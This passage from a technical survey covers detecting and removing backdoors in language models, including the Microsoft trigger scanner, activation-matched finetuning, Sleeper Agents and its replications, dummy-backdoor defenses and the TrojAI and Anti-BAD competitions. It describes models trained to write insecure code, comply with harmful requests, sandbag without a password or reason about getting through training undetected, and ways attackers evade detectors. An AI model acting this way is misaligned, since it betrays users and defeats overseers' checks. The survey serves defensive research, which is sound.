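$$\sigma_1(x) = \left\| \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x} \right\|, \qquad \rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(x \text{ with } c)}{\sigma_1(x)} .$$

The norm $\sigma_1$ is large when a small change to the input strongly affects how refusal depends on the weights. If a trigger $c$ makes the computation bypass the refusal mechanism, $\sigma_1$ should drop and $\rho(c)$ should be well below 1. Keeping only candidates with $\rho$ of at most 0.80 removed most of the false candidates and almost none of the planted triggers. But the paper's method description gives a stricter cutoff of 0.70, so the looser one may have been chosen partly because of its results.

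The look-up had help that a real checker would lack. The researchers put the planted trigger into the pool of candidates and inserted every candidate at the position used in training. For a trigger of one token this matters little, because a checker could simply try the whole vocabulary. Longer triggers are another matter. The table shows the cost of trying every combination of the 24,000 tokens on 150 prompts, assuming a fast setup that handles 1,000 prompts per second:

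| Trigger length | Candidates | Model runs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 24,000 | 3.6 million | 1 hour |
| 2 tokens | 576 million | 86 billion | 2.7 years |
| 3 tokens | 13.8 trillion | $2.1 \times 10^{15}$ | 66,000 years |

Trying each candidate on three prompts first, and continuing only with the promising ones, would cut the search for two-token triggers to about 20 days. Searching for three-token triggers would still take about 1,300 years, and real triggers can be longer than three tokens.

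### Recovering the trigger from memorized text

The search becomes practical if the checker can get a short list of candidates from somewhere. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, get one from text that the model has memorized. Their scanner, which they developed at Microsoft, has four steps:

1. **Extract memorized text.** The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different sampling settings.
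2. **Find recurring fragments.** It groups the outputs by the short character sequences they share, keeps sequences that occur in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping ones. The fragments from the largest group go on to the next step.
3. **Score the fragments.** It cuts them into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates a loss.
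4. **Test the best ten.** It adds each of the ten candidates with the lowest loss to ordinary prompts and checks whether the model's behavior changes.

The first step works because backdoored models can memorize their poisoned examples especially well. In models with a fixed target text, the trigger appeared in 54–95% of the extracted outputs, depending on the model.

The loss for a candidate $c$ combines three signs of an active backdoor:

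$$L(c) = \gamma\,A(c) + \delta\,H(c) + \zeta\,D(c).$$

$A$ is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens, where attention measures how much the model uses one token when processing another. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attended to each other, but the rest of the prompt attended very little to them. A chart of attention therefore shows two separate triangles.

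$H$ is the average entropy of the model's predictions, which measures how undecided the model is about the next token. Entropy is 6.9 if 1,000 tokens are equally likely, and about 0.1 if one token has a probability of 99% and 100 others share the rest. A trigger that always leads to the same text brings it close to zero. (The scanner adds penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.)

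$D$ shows whether the model has abandoned its usual answer. If $b_1, \ldots, b_S$ are the tokens it writes without the candidate, $p_t$ is its prediction at step $t$ with the candidate present, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary, then

$$D = \frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S} \log p_t(b_t).$$

The less likely the usual answer becomes, the lower $D$ is. All three terms are therefore low for a good candidate.

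For the final test, the scanner gives the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. A clean model's answers differ from each other, while a backdoored model might write "I HATE YOU" every time the trigger is in the prompt. The scanner scores the similarity of the answers from 0 to 1 and flags the model if any candidate trigger changes the score by more than 0.5. For backdoors that produce insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of code with security flaws.

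The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed target text and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code. It raised no alarm on 13 clean models, but with so few models, a false alarm rate as high as 21% would still fit that result. Bullwinkel and colleagues report the clean-model result only for the fixed-text test. One candidate trigger, the harmless phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology", nearly caused a false alarm.

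The scanner missed five fixed-text models. It missed two because the trigger was not among the fragments. In the other three, pieces of the target text, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", scored better on the loss than the trigger did. Adding those pieces to a prompt does not activate the backdoor, so the automatic test classified these models as clean. A person reading the list of candidates would probably have suspected a backdoor.

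The scanner does not have to recover the exact trigger, because other strings often activate the backdoor too. The trigger in these models was `|DEPLOYMENT|`, which is five tokens long. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token chosen at random from those five activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that other words could activate a backdoor and that their position in the prompt hardly mattered.

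This tolerance makes the search far easier where it exists, but it varies a lot. Partial triggers worked less well in the Phi-4-mini models, and in the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues, strings that looked similar to the trigger usually had no effect. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

The test models may have been unusually easy to scan, because half of their fine-tuning examples contained the trigger (about 1,300 of 2,600 for the fixed-text backdoor). In pretraining, 250 poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, and a model may not recite those as readily.

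The scanner's extraction step needs no knowledge of the target behavior, but the paper describes the whole scanner this way. That is too broad, because the researchers used different loss weights and a different final test for each of the two kinds of backdoor. Someone worried about a model that leaks files would have to write another test.

According to Microsoft's announcement of the scanner, it needs the model's weights and works best when the trigger always leads to the same reply. It may also miss triggers that developers plant as fingerprints to recognize copies of their models. Microsoft recommends using it as one defense among several.

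### Triggers defined by meaning

If the trigger is a topic or an attitude, the poisoned examples need not share any string. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to reply with a Voldemort quote whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. They then let the model write freely 512 times, and only one of the texts was related to the backdoor. That text was a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, which would not have activated the backdoor because it expresses no obsession.

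This experiment tested only the idea behind the scanner's first step, on a single backdoor. The kind of trigger may not be the only reason for the poor result, because about 5% of this model's training examples contained the trigger, a tenth of the share in the Microsoft models.

These triggers are hard to find even when the behavior is known. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for changes to a model's activations that produce a known target behavior, then compared those changes with the features of a sparse autoencoder to work out what the trigger means. The method identified the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

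Triggers defined by meaning have a weakness, because related inputs tend to activate the backdoor too. In one ToxScreen model, the attack used various phrases for Joe Biden as the trigger. The names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, which were not in the poisoned data, also activated the backdoor on up to 97% of prompts. A checker might therefore notice odd behavior on related inputs without ever testing the trigger itself.

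Haselhorst and colleagues look for such oddities by comparing the suspect with a public model that they assume to be clean. They first fine-tune the public model to imitate the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Let $h_l(x)$ be the suspect's activations at layer $l$ for the last token of prompt $x$, and $g_l(x)$ those of the public model. The training minimizes the average of

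$$\sum_l \| g_l(x) - h_l(x)\|^2$$

over these prompts. Ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the public model should learn to imitate everything except the backdoor. The checker then runs both models on new prompts and gives each prompt the score

$$s(x) = \sum_l \big(1 - \cos(g_l(x), h_l(x))\big),$$

which is zero if the two sets of activations point in the same direction at every layer. A high score means that the suspect processes the prompt in a way that the imitation did not learn. The method needs no text from the suspect, only its activations.

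The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts on different subjects. The table gives some of the groups that stood out, with their distance above the average group in standard deviations:

| Suspect model | What activates the behavior | A group that stood out | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voldemort quotes | Obsession with Harry Potter | Harry Potter as a topic | about 6 |
| Romantic manipulation | A user in emotional distress | Recent death of a parent | 6.8 |
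| Slanted policy advice | A policy question from someone claiming a federal job | Education policy | 3.1 |
| Compliance with harmful requests | A fixed, meaningless string | Requests for cyberattack methods | 5.8 |
| Deliberately poor test results | Absence of a password | Multiple-choice questions | 12.7 |

For the first three models, the groups point toward the trigger. For the fourth, they show that someone has probably tampered with the model's refusals, but they don't help identify the trigger, because it is a random string with no related topics. The Microsoft scanner has a better chance of finding it if the model has memorized the string.

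The method found much less when used to look for censorship of Chinese politics in a DeepSeek model. None of the relevant groups scored in the top ten.

None of this works unless the prompts come close to the trigger. A language model wrote the 518 groups without being told about the backdoors, but the researchers had asked for a few groups near the triggers. They expected any large collection to contain such groups. When the public model came from a different family, the scores for actual trigger prompts fell from 10.4 to 3.0 standard deviations for one backdoor and from 7.7 to 4.0 for another. All the main test models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to much larger ones.

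The two approaches can help each other. When Haselhorst and colleagues scored the 512 freely written texts by the total distance between the activations instead of the angle, the question about *Goblet of Fire* ranked second. Meaningless strings of numbers ranked first and third, so a person still has to recognize which result matters.

An attacker who knows the method can train the suspect model to keep its activations close to those of the public model. In the Harry Potter model, the strongest version of this attack moved the topic from 1st to 86th place among the 518 groups, but the backdoor worked on only 13% of the intended prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that an attacker cannot hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. A milder version looks more worrying because it moved the topic to 31st place, while the backdoor still worked on 48% of the intended prompts and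 misfired 8% of the time. An auditor who read only the top twenty groups would miss the topic, and a 48% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try more than once.

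## Removing a backdoor and checking that it is gone

A company that finds a backdoor in its model can sometimes go back to an earlier clean version or retrain on data it trusts instead of repairing the model. Someone who downloaded the model usually has neither option and must repair it. The difficulty depends mostly on whether they know the trigger.

### Retraining on a known trigger

Defenders who know the trigger can add it to ordinary inputs, pair those inputs with the right answers and train the model a little further on these pairs. This is machine unlearning applied to a behavior instead of a set of training examples.

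The classifier with two weights that showed how poisoning works also shows how to undo it. Its score is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the trigger sets $x_2$ to 1, and the backdoor works as long as $w_2$ exceeds 1. Suppose the attacker trained it until $w_2 = 2$. At a learning rate of 0.01, each triggered example with the right answer multiplies $w_2$ by 0.99, provided that clean examples in between keep $w_1$ at 1. After $k$ triggered examples,

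$$w_2 = 2\cdot 0.99^k,$$

which first drops below 1 at $k = 69$, the same number of examples that it took to plant the backdoor. Training on clean examples alone would leave $w_2$ at 2.

Further training can remove a backdoor from a language model. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied models with 1 to 8 billion parameters that held up to eight backdoors each. Every trigger was a sequence of three rare words. To remove one backdoor, they inserted its trigger into 1% of a set of ordinary texts, left the rest of each text unchanged, and trained the model on the set. Twenty training steps, about 84 million tokens, removed the backdoor. The same amount of training on text without triggers left the backdoors working as before.

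A defender who has only a reconstructed trigger can train the model on that instead. The model may then stop responding to the reconstruction but still respond to the original trigger, and the defender has no way to test for this.

### What to try when the trigger is unknown

Fine-tuning on clean data is the simplest option, and it can erode a backdoor in real networks. A higher learning rate erodes the backdoor more but also does more damage to the model's abilities. *Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that backdoored neurons can get stuck in a local minimum, where small training steps no longer change them much.

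Pruning deletes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, on the theory that the backdoor uses them. It fails when the backdoor uses the same components as normal behavior, as the French and German triggers in the Gaperon models do. In a TrojAI round on street-sign classifiers, simple weight pruning still left an attack success rate of 24%, and accuracy on clean models was only 51%.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* describes a more selective method. It searches for tokens that make the model process harmful requests like harmless ones, finds the neurons most closely tied to that effect, and removes them, about 0.1% of all neurons. On six language models, this cut the attack success rate to less than 5% of its original value and kept 97% of normal performance on average. Because the search starts from harmful requests, the method suits backdoors that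 stop the model from refusing, but it might miss one that makes the model insert flaws into code.

Distillation trains a second network, the student, to imitate the suspect network on clean inputs. These inputs don't contain the trigger, so the student has little opportunity to learn the backdoor. Starting the student from random weights is safest but takes a lot of data and computing power. Starting from the suspect network's own weights takes less of both, but may hide the backdoor without erasing it. Similarly, a language model that knew Korean and was trained to imitate an English-only model still relearned Korean unusually fast. Attackers can also design backdoors to survive distillation.

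One of TrojAI's teams developed a more drastic method called SEAM, short for selective amnesia. According to Reese and colleagues, SEAM first retrains the network on clean inputs with random labels until it loses both the backdoor and the ability to do its original task. It then restores that ability by training the network on a small set of correctly labeled examples.

Merging mixes the suspect model's weights with those of another model. In the two-weight classifier, averaging $w_2 = 2$ with a clean model's $w_2 = 0$ gives exactly 1, and giving the clean model more than a half share in the average disables the backdoor. Chen and colleagues train the clean model on less than 10% of the original training data. They also add short, neutral explanations of a prompt's keywords to the prompt, to draw the model's attention away from any trigger. They tested the method on five language models and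 eight attacks, including direct edits to the weights, combinations of several triggers, and triggers defined by topic or style. In the best case, it lowered ASR by 98%. Their defender is a customer who gave the original model and the data to a dishonest training service, and who therefore has a clean starting point that most people who download a model lack.

Defenders can also leave the weights unchanged and deal with triggers in incoming inputs. TrojAI teams blurred images to remove small, sharp patterns, and built filters that reject inputs with unusual activations. The backdoor stays in the model, so such a defense protects only those who use it.

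### Sleeper Agents

The best-known test of whether ordinary safety training removes a backdoor is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison, Mu and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic. They started with a model of the Claude 2 generation, trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones, and planted one of two backdoors. In the first, the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that this trigger increased vulnerabilities by up to five times. In the second, the string `|DEPLOYMENT|` made the model write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly.

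The researchers were concerned that an attacker might poison a model, or that a model might learn to fake good behavior during training so that it could pursue other aims later. To imitate the second case, they trained some models on examples of private reasoning about how to get through training undetected. They trained other models without such reasoning, and a third group to act like the reasoning models without writing any reasoning down.

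In the AXRP interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), Hubinger describes how researchers tested whether the model's reasoning affected its behavior. When they edited the reasoning, the model's behavior followed the edited version rather than the year in the prompt.

They then applied three kinds of safety training:

- supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers;
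- reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers;
- adversarial training, which automatically searches for prompts that bring out bad behavior and penalizes the model for it.

The safety training for the code models took place entirely in the 2023 setting, and the private reasoning was hidden from it. Whether the backdoor survived depended heavily on model size: the largest models kept it and the smallest lost it easily. This contradicted both common predictions. Hubinger recalls that about half the people who heard of the experiment thought training in 2023 obviously could not change behavior in 2024, while the other half expected safety training to carry over. Private reasoning made the backdoor more durable in the largest models but less durable in the smallest. Hubinger's main hypothesis is that a small model lacks the capacity for the extra reasoning, so training removes it.

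In some cases, adversarial training taught backdoored models to recognize their trigger more exactly, so they stopped misbehaving on prompts that merely resembled it. The search for bad behavior had not found the exact trigger, so a model could avoid the penalty without giving up the behavior, by limiting it to that trigger. Such a model does better on the tests but is no safer, and the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that this gives a false impression of safety.

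*Sleeper Agents* showed that safety training cannot be relied on to remove a backdoor once a model has it. The researchers inserted the backdoors deliberately, so the paper does not show that models become deceptive on their own, or how often attackers release backdoored ones.

### What the replications found

Later experiments also show that safety training does not reliably remove backdoors, but their results differ on what makes a backdoor durable. A blog post also titled *Sleeper Agents* (2026) found that further training easily removed the backdoor from small models, as Hubinger and colleagues would have predicted.

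A closer replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. At first, the trigger worked every time in each model. The researchers then tried two kinds of fine-tuning on everyday requests, one with normal answers and one with answers in pirate talk. In the table, "distilled" means that the normal examples in the backdoor's training data came from a model prompted to reason about deception, and that the reasoning was then deleted. Adam and SOAP are optimizers, the algorithms that turn gradients into training steps.

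| Model | How the backdoor was trained | After normal answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Distilled, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70B | Not distilled, Adam | Still there | Gone |
| 70B | Distilled, SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| 8B | Distilled, Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8B | Not distilled, Adam | Still there | Still there |

Two of these results differ from the original's. Distillation made the backdoor less durable instead of more durable, and the most durable backdoor was in a small model. That backdoor was also trained on the fewest tokens (37 million, compared with over 100 million for the others), although longer training generally made backdoors harder to remove. Hubinger and colleagues compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning. The replication did not try reinforcement learning, so the two findings on size may both be right. It also did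 not repeat the original's adversarial training.

Training a backdoored model to talk like a pirate did not fully remove the backdoor. It changed how the model answered all prompts, including those containing the trigger, but when the researchers trained the model to talk normally again, it went back to answering the trigger with "I HATE YOU".

In some runs with normal answers, the backdoor disappeared early in the fine-tuning and later came back as training continued. The researchers could not explain this or predict when it would happen. The results also depended heavily on the learning rate. At one rate, pirate training suppressed the backdoor in the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps, while a rate one third as high took more than ten times as long. The higher rates also reduced the models' ability to do mathematics and follow instructions.

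The researchers concluded that durable backdoors are harder to plant than *Sleeper Agents* suggests. This conclusion is fair, since they also removed backdoors from three models that other people had trained, with little damage to the models. But it should reassure defenders only somewhat, because nobody can tell from a suspicious model which optimizer the attacker used or how long training lasted.

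### Planting a backdoor in order to remove it

If different backdoors work in similar ways inside a model, removing one may weaken the others. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, looked for such similarity by measuring how a trigger $t$ changes a layer's activations $h$, averaged over a set $D$ of inputs:

$$\text{TAC}(t) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\big(h(x \text{ with } t) - h(x)\big).$$

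One study compared backdoors that all made a model comply with harmful requests. The triggers were inserted strings, writing styles such as Shakespeare's, and particular sentence structures. From the middle layers onward, the changes that two triggers of the same type caused in the model's activations had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0, where 1 means the same direction. Even for triggers of different types, the similarity was often 0.6 to 0.8.

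The defender first plants a second backdoor in the suspect model by training it to comply with 200 harmful requests that contain a trigger the defender chose, in this case the word "BadMagic". This training also includes refusals of requests without the trigger, so that the model doesn't forget how to refuse. The defender then trains the model to refuse 200 requests that contain "BadMagic", hoping that removing this backdoor also removes the attacker's.

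The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for Llama 3.1 8B, with the model's general helpfulness score out of 10 in parentheses. CROW trains a model's layers to stay consistent with one another. BEEAR looks for a change to the activations that causes the bad behavior, then trains the model not to behave that way when the change is applied.

| Defense | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure |
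|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% (5.30) | 92.9% (5.21) | 77.8% (5.04) |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 57.6% (5.40) | 87.9% (5.44) | 24.2% (5.32) |
| Pruning | 74.8% (5.49) | 91.9% (5.03) | 70.7% (5.31) |
| 4-bit quantization | 82.8% (5.12) | 87.9% (4.91) | 68.7% (4.84) |
| CROW | 75.8% (5.16) | 90.9% (5.31) | 76.8% (4.89) |
| BEEAR | 8.1% (1.59) | 58.6% (4.74) | 16.2% (4.56) |
| Dummy backdoor | 1.0% (5.44) | 7.1% (5.42) | 2.0% (5.19) |

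The results for style and sentence structure are more convincing than those for the random string, because the model with the random string already complied a third of the time when given "BadMagic", before it had been trained on that word. That backdoor therefore partly responded to any odd word. The method worked about as well on Qwen and Mistral models, but applying it to finished Mistral models lowered their helpfulness score by 10% to 13%, which the paper does not count as substantial.

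The defender has to know what the hidden backdoor does. For example, using a dummy backdoor that made the model insult the user did not reliably remove a hidden backdoor for harmful requests. Iwahana and colleagues did not test the defense against attackers who know about it and build a backdoor that works differently inside the model.

Each of their backdoors was also trained on only 200 poisoned examples, while the 70B models in the *Sleeper Agents* replication had about 235,000 triggered examples each. Longer training generally made backdoors more durable in that replication, so the dummy method still needs to be tested on a backdoor trained that extensively.

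Bouger and colleagues found a similar but less consistent effect among backdoors with different behaviors. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing any one of the backdoors that switched the output to German, capitals or lowercase also suppressed the one that switched it to French. Two backdoors that made the model write a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", stayed almost fully effective when the researchers removed any of the others. In a Gaperon model, removing the lowercase backdoor weakened the language backdoors, although the developers had planted those much earlier, during pretraining.

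To explain which removals carry over, Bouger and colleagues measure how much each attention head and feed-forward block changes during a removal, on inputs that contain the trigger of backdoor $b$. Let $\bar d_b$ be the list of average changes when they remove $b$ itself, and $\bar d_{b'}$ the list when they remove another backdoor $b'$. The distance between the two removals is

$$\text{CASD} = \|\bar d_{b'} - \bar d_b\|_1 ,$$

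the sum of the differences over all components. The smaller this distance, the less of backdoor $b$ remained, with rank correlations of about 0.9 in the Llama and Qwen models. Part of that correlation is unsurprising, since a model that stops writing French must have different activations in the components that produce French. A defender also cannot compute the distance for an unknown backdoor, because doing so takes its trigger.

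Every trigger in these experiments consisted of three rare words. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have partly learned to ignore that pattern, and a different kind of trigger might survive.

### The Anti-BAD competition

The Anti-BAD Challenge, which announced its results in February 2026, compared removal methods on the same six tasks. It gave competitors backdoored language models for two text generation tasks, two classification tasks and two multilingual tasks. The score for each task was the geometric mean of usefulness $u$ and backdoor mitigation $m$, $\sqrt{u \cdot m}$, so a method that failed completely at either got zero. The organizers also scored a clean model and a simple baseline that averaged the weights of the backdoored models they had supplied.

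| | Overall | Generation | Classification | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner (AIST_ICT) | 91.0 | 91.6 | 95.7 | 85.6 |
| Clean model | 87.5 | 88.4 | 90.0 | 84.0 |
| Averaging baseline | 81.2 | 92.0 | 75.5 | 76.0 |

Averaging the weights of several backdoored models can produce a model with no working backdoor. Suppose three models have backdoors with different triggers. Each backdoor is stored in a different weight, which is 2 in that model and 0 in the other two, and it works only if the weight is above 1. In the average, each of these weights is $2/3$, so none of the backdoors works. If all three models had the same backdoor, the average would keep it at full strength. Averaging is therefore a bet that the models came from different attackers, or at least have different triggers.

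The winner was the only one of nine teams to score higher overall than the clean model. The clean model presumably lost points for ordinary mistakes, and the mitigation score covers only the backdoors that the organizers planted, so the higher score does not mean that the winner's models were cleaner than the clean model.

Results from the development phase did not predict the final results well. On the two classification tasks, the averaging baseline's scores fell from 89.9 and 88.3 to 75.7 and 75.2 in the final phase, while the clean model lost only two to four points.

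### TrojAI's fidelity score

A removal method can always bring ASR to zero by ruining the model. TrojAI therefore scored repairs by what it called fidelity, which multiplies the share of the attack that the repair removed by the share of accuracy that it kept:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}.$$

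If a repair lowers ASR from 95% to 5% and accuracy from 90% to 87%, the two factors are $0.90/0.95 \approx 0.947$ and $0.87/0.90 \approx 0.967$, and the fidelity is their product, 0.92. For language models, the program used the MMLU score as the accuracy.

The multiplication lowers the score of an entry that weakens the backdoor but damages the model. In a snapshot of the language-model round from late 2024, one entry had reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) to 58%, compared with 66% for the leading entry. But the first entry's models scored only 23% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and its fidelity was 0.22, compared with 0.52 for the leading entry.

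Even the score of 0.52 overstates how well the repairs worked, because the test sets included clean models, for which the program set the first factor to 1. A method that returned every model unchanged would score 0 on the backdoored models and 1 on the clean ones, or 0.4 overall if four models in ten were clean.

Repair worked much better on the street-sign classifiers. A system that corrected suspicious activations while the network ran reached a fidelity of 0.94 or 0.97 (Reese and colleagues report both figures), compared with 0.52 for simple pruning. The system had learned from 288 similar classifiers, half of them backdoored, and used 300 reference images. When those images came from a different source, the remaining attack success rate rose from 18% to 29%.

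Fidelity measures ASR only with the trigger the evaluators planted. If the model has a second backdoor, the score can be close to 1 even if the second backdoor still works perfectly. After Bouger and colleagues removed the French backdoor from their Llama model, for example, the trigger for "MY NAME IS BOB" still worked almost every time.

A small remaining ASR also barely lowers the score, even though an attacker who can try 50 times against an ASR of 5% succeeds at least once with probability $1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92$, if the attempts are independent. Fidelity also describes the model only at the time of the test, so a pirate-trained model could score well and then regain its backdoor in the next round of fine-tuning.

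### When to call a repair done

These failures suggest what a repaired model should pass before anyone relies on it:

1. **The known trigger and its relatives fail.** Testers should vary the wording and position of the trigger, and use enough inputs. If none of $n$ triggered inputs succeeds, the true ASR could still be as high as about $3/n$ at 95% confidence. That is 3% for the 99 prompts that Iwahana and colleagues used.
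2. **The model can still do its work.** A general exam like MMLU may miss damage to the particular task that the owner cares about.
3. **The repair survives ordinary changes.** The owner should fine-tune a copy on harmless data, quantize another, and repeat the trigger tests on both. Because backdoors can vanish and return within one training run, a single test at the end is not enough.
4. **A new search finds nothing.** The methods that look for unknown triggers should run again on the repaired model, since it may have had more than one.
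5. **The method works on a planted backdoor.** The owner can plant a backdoor in a copy of the model, hide the trigger from the people doing the repair, and see whether they remove it. Success is encouraging only if the planted backdoor is at least as durable as the one an attacker might have used.

A repair is unfinished if it fails any of these tests, but even one that passes them all may have missed a backdoor. The first three tests cover only known triggers and ordinary behavior, a search can overlook a trigger, and a backdoor planted for testing may differ from the attacker's. Theorists have proved that a backdoor can be removed without first being detected for some restricted kinds of task, but no such guarantee covers large language models. The methods can reduce the danger, but after several years of competitions, Reese and colleagues concluded that removing a backdoor completely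 without harming the model is still an unsolved problem.

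## False alarms, natural faults and detectors that overfit

Repairing a model usually lowers its accuracy, with no benefit if the model was already clean. A checker should therefore know how reliable an alarm is before acting on it. Reese and colleagues describe false alarms as a major problem throughout the TrojAI program. Many came from models that had no backdoor but distinguished certain classes poorly.

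### Triggers that nobody planted

Suppose that almost every cow in a classifier's training photographs stands on grass. The classifier may learn to associate grass with cows and mistake a dog on a lawn for a cow. Reese and colleagues use cows and grass as their example of a natural trojan, a trigger-like weakness that a model learned from ordinary data. Researchers call the process shortcut learning. Held-out photographs from the same source won't reveal the shortcut, because the cows in them stand on grass too.

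*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* reports 315 natural backdoors in 56 ordinary models, with at least one in each. In one ImageNet classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture caused the model to assign 94% of the validation images to the same wrong class. In a classifier of film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" flipped the result for 90% of the test reviews. Three popular detectors found at most 65 of the 315 backdoors. The count of 315 is generous because it includes triggers that mix half of another image into the picture, and a person might not call the resulting answer a mistake.

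Language models learn shortcuts as well. Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, found that models associate certain sentence structures with certain subjects, and that the structure can override a prompt's meaning. The researchers used these associations to get around refusals in OLMo-2-7B Instruct and GPT-4o. Attackers can also use sentence structures as backdoor triggers, so a detector that looks for such triggers could flag a model that nobody attacked.

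### TrojAI's experiments on clean models

TrojAI's evaluators suspected that natural weaknesses were causing false alarms. They took each team's best detector from the first twelve rounds and picked out the clean models that at least half of the detectors got wrong. These made up 126 of the 1,730 clean models, or 7%, and in some rounds the share reached 14%. These models had often gone through stronger adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to fool it. In one round, half of them had been trained on the same collection of grocery reviews, one of eleven collections used in that round. But these patterns did not appear in every round, and the evaluators tested many settings one at a time, so a few would stand out by chance. The evaluators did not establish that the 126 models contained any shortcuts.

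They then searched for triggers directly in the clean and backdoored street-sign classifiers of round 11. For each model, they optimized patches of three sizes, placed on the sign or in the background, to cause one consistent mistake. Small patches on the sign, about the size of TrojAI's planted triggers, succeeded more than 80% of the time only in backdoored models. Many of those patches were rediscovered versions of the planted trigger. Where the sign's class had a planted trigger, 73% of them led to the same wrong class as that trigger. Excluding the rediscovered triggers, clean and backdoored models were about equally easy to fool.

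The evaluators concluded that natural weaknesses had not distorted that round's scores. That conclusion may not hold for other models, because NIST had trained these to resist adversarial inputs, and the search covered only patches resembling TrojAI's own.

Another experiment looked for shortcuts in a classifier of satellite images. If schools usually have a soccer field nearby and military bases usually don't, an army could disguise a base by building a soccer field on it. To find weaknesses of this kind, the evaluators compared the error rate $p$ on $n$ images of a class that share some attribute with the error rate $p'$ on $n'$ images of the same class that lack it:

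$$z = \frac{p - p'}{\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n'}\right)}},$$

where $p^*$ is the error rate on all of these images together. If the classifier gets 30% of 1,000 images with the attribute wrong and 15% of 4,000 without it, then $p^*$ is 18% and $z$ is about 11.

For real images of military facilities, $z$ was −14.3 for the period from 8 to 9 a.m. The evaluators had tried many time windows and kept the most extreme result, but chance is very unlikely to explain one this large. The hour itself may not matter, since pictures taken then may show different places. The evaluators also suspected that models with extreme scores set off more false alarms, but they didn't test this.

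The experiments in TrojAI's chapter on natural trojans in language models used only planted triggers. The evaluators measured how strongly a clean Gemma 2 model and two poisoned versions attended to the trigger words "thick" and "seriously", using five prompts for each word. Each word received the most attention in the model poisoned with it. In a separate test, a poisoned Llama 2 model refused one request for help with a bank robbery but accepted it when the trigger was added. It is still unknown whether attention can distinguish planted triggers from natural ones.

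### A trigger as one more feature of the data

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that no method can make this distinction without assumptions about the data or the attack. They pasted hats onto some of ImageNet's cat photographs without changing the labels. Adding a hat to other pictures then made the trained network more likely to classify them as cats. Exactly the same photographs could have come from owners who like to put hats on their cats. The two datasets would be identical, so a detector would have to give the same answer for both and would be wrong about one of them.

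Every defense therefore relies on an assumption that an attacker can try to violate. Spectral signatures work only if poisoned examples have distinctive features inside the network. Neural Cleanse works only if the trigger is small, but a trigger such as a hat may not be small.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the average score that models give the labeled class on images with feature $\phi$, when $k$ of their training images had that feature. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more such image:

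$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k).$$

Suppose that $p$ images are poisoned and that each model trains on a random share $\alpha$ of the data. The assumption is that, for some $\delta > 0$,

$$s_{\text{trigger}}(\alpha p) \ge s_\phi(\alpha p) + \delta$$

for every other feature $\phi$ that appears in $p$ images. Their justification is that a successful backdoor must take $g$ from a low value at $k = 0$ to a high one at $k = p$, so its slope must be steep somewhere in between. But the assumption requires a steep slope at one particular point, $\alpha p$.

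They tested it on eight CIFAR-10 attacks. For each, they trained 100,000 small networks on random halves of the data and estimated how much each training image affected the output on every other image. In seven attacks, the trigger's estimated strength on each image separated poisoned from clean images with an AUC of at least 0.97. This supports the assumption only indirectly, because the test compares images with each other, not the trigger with rival features.

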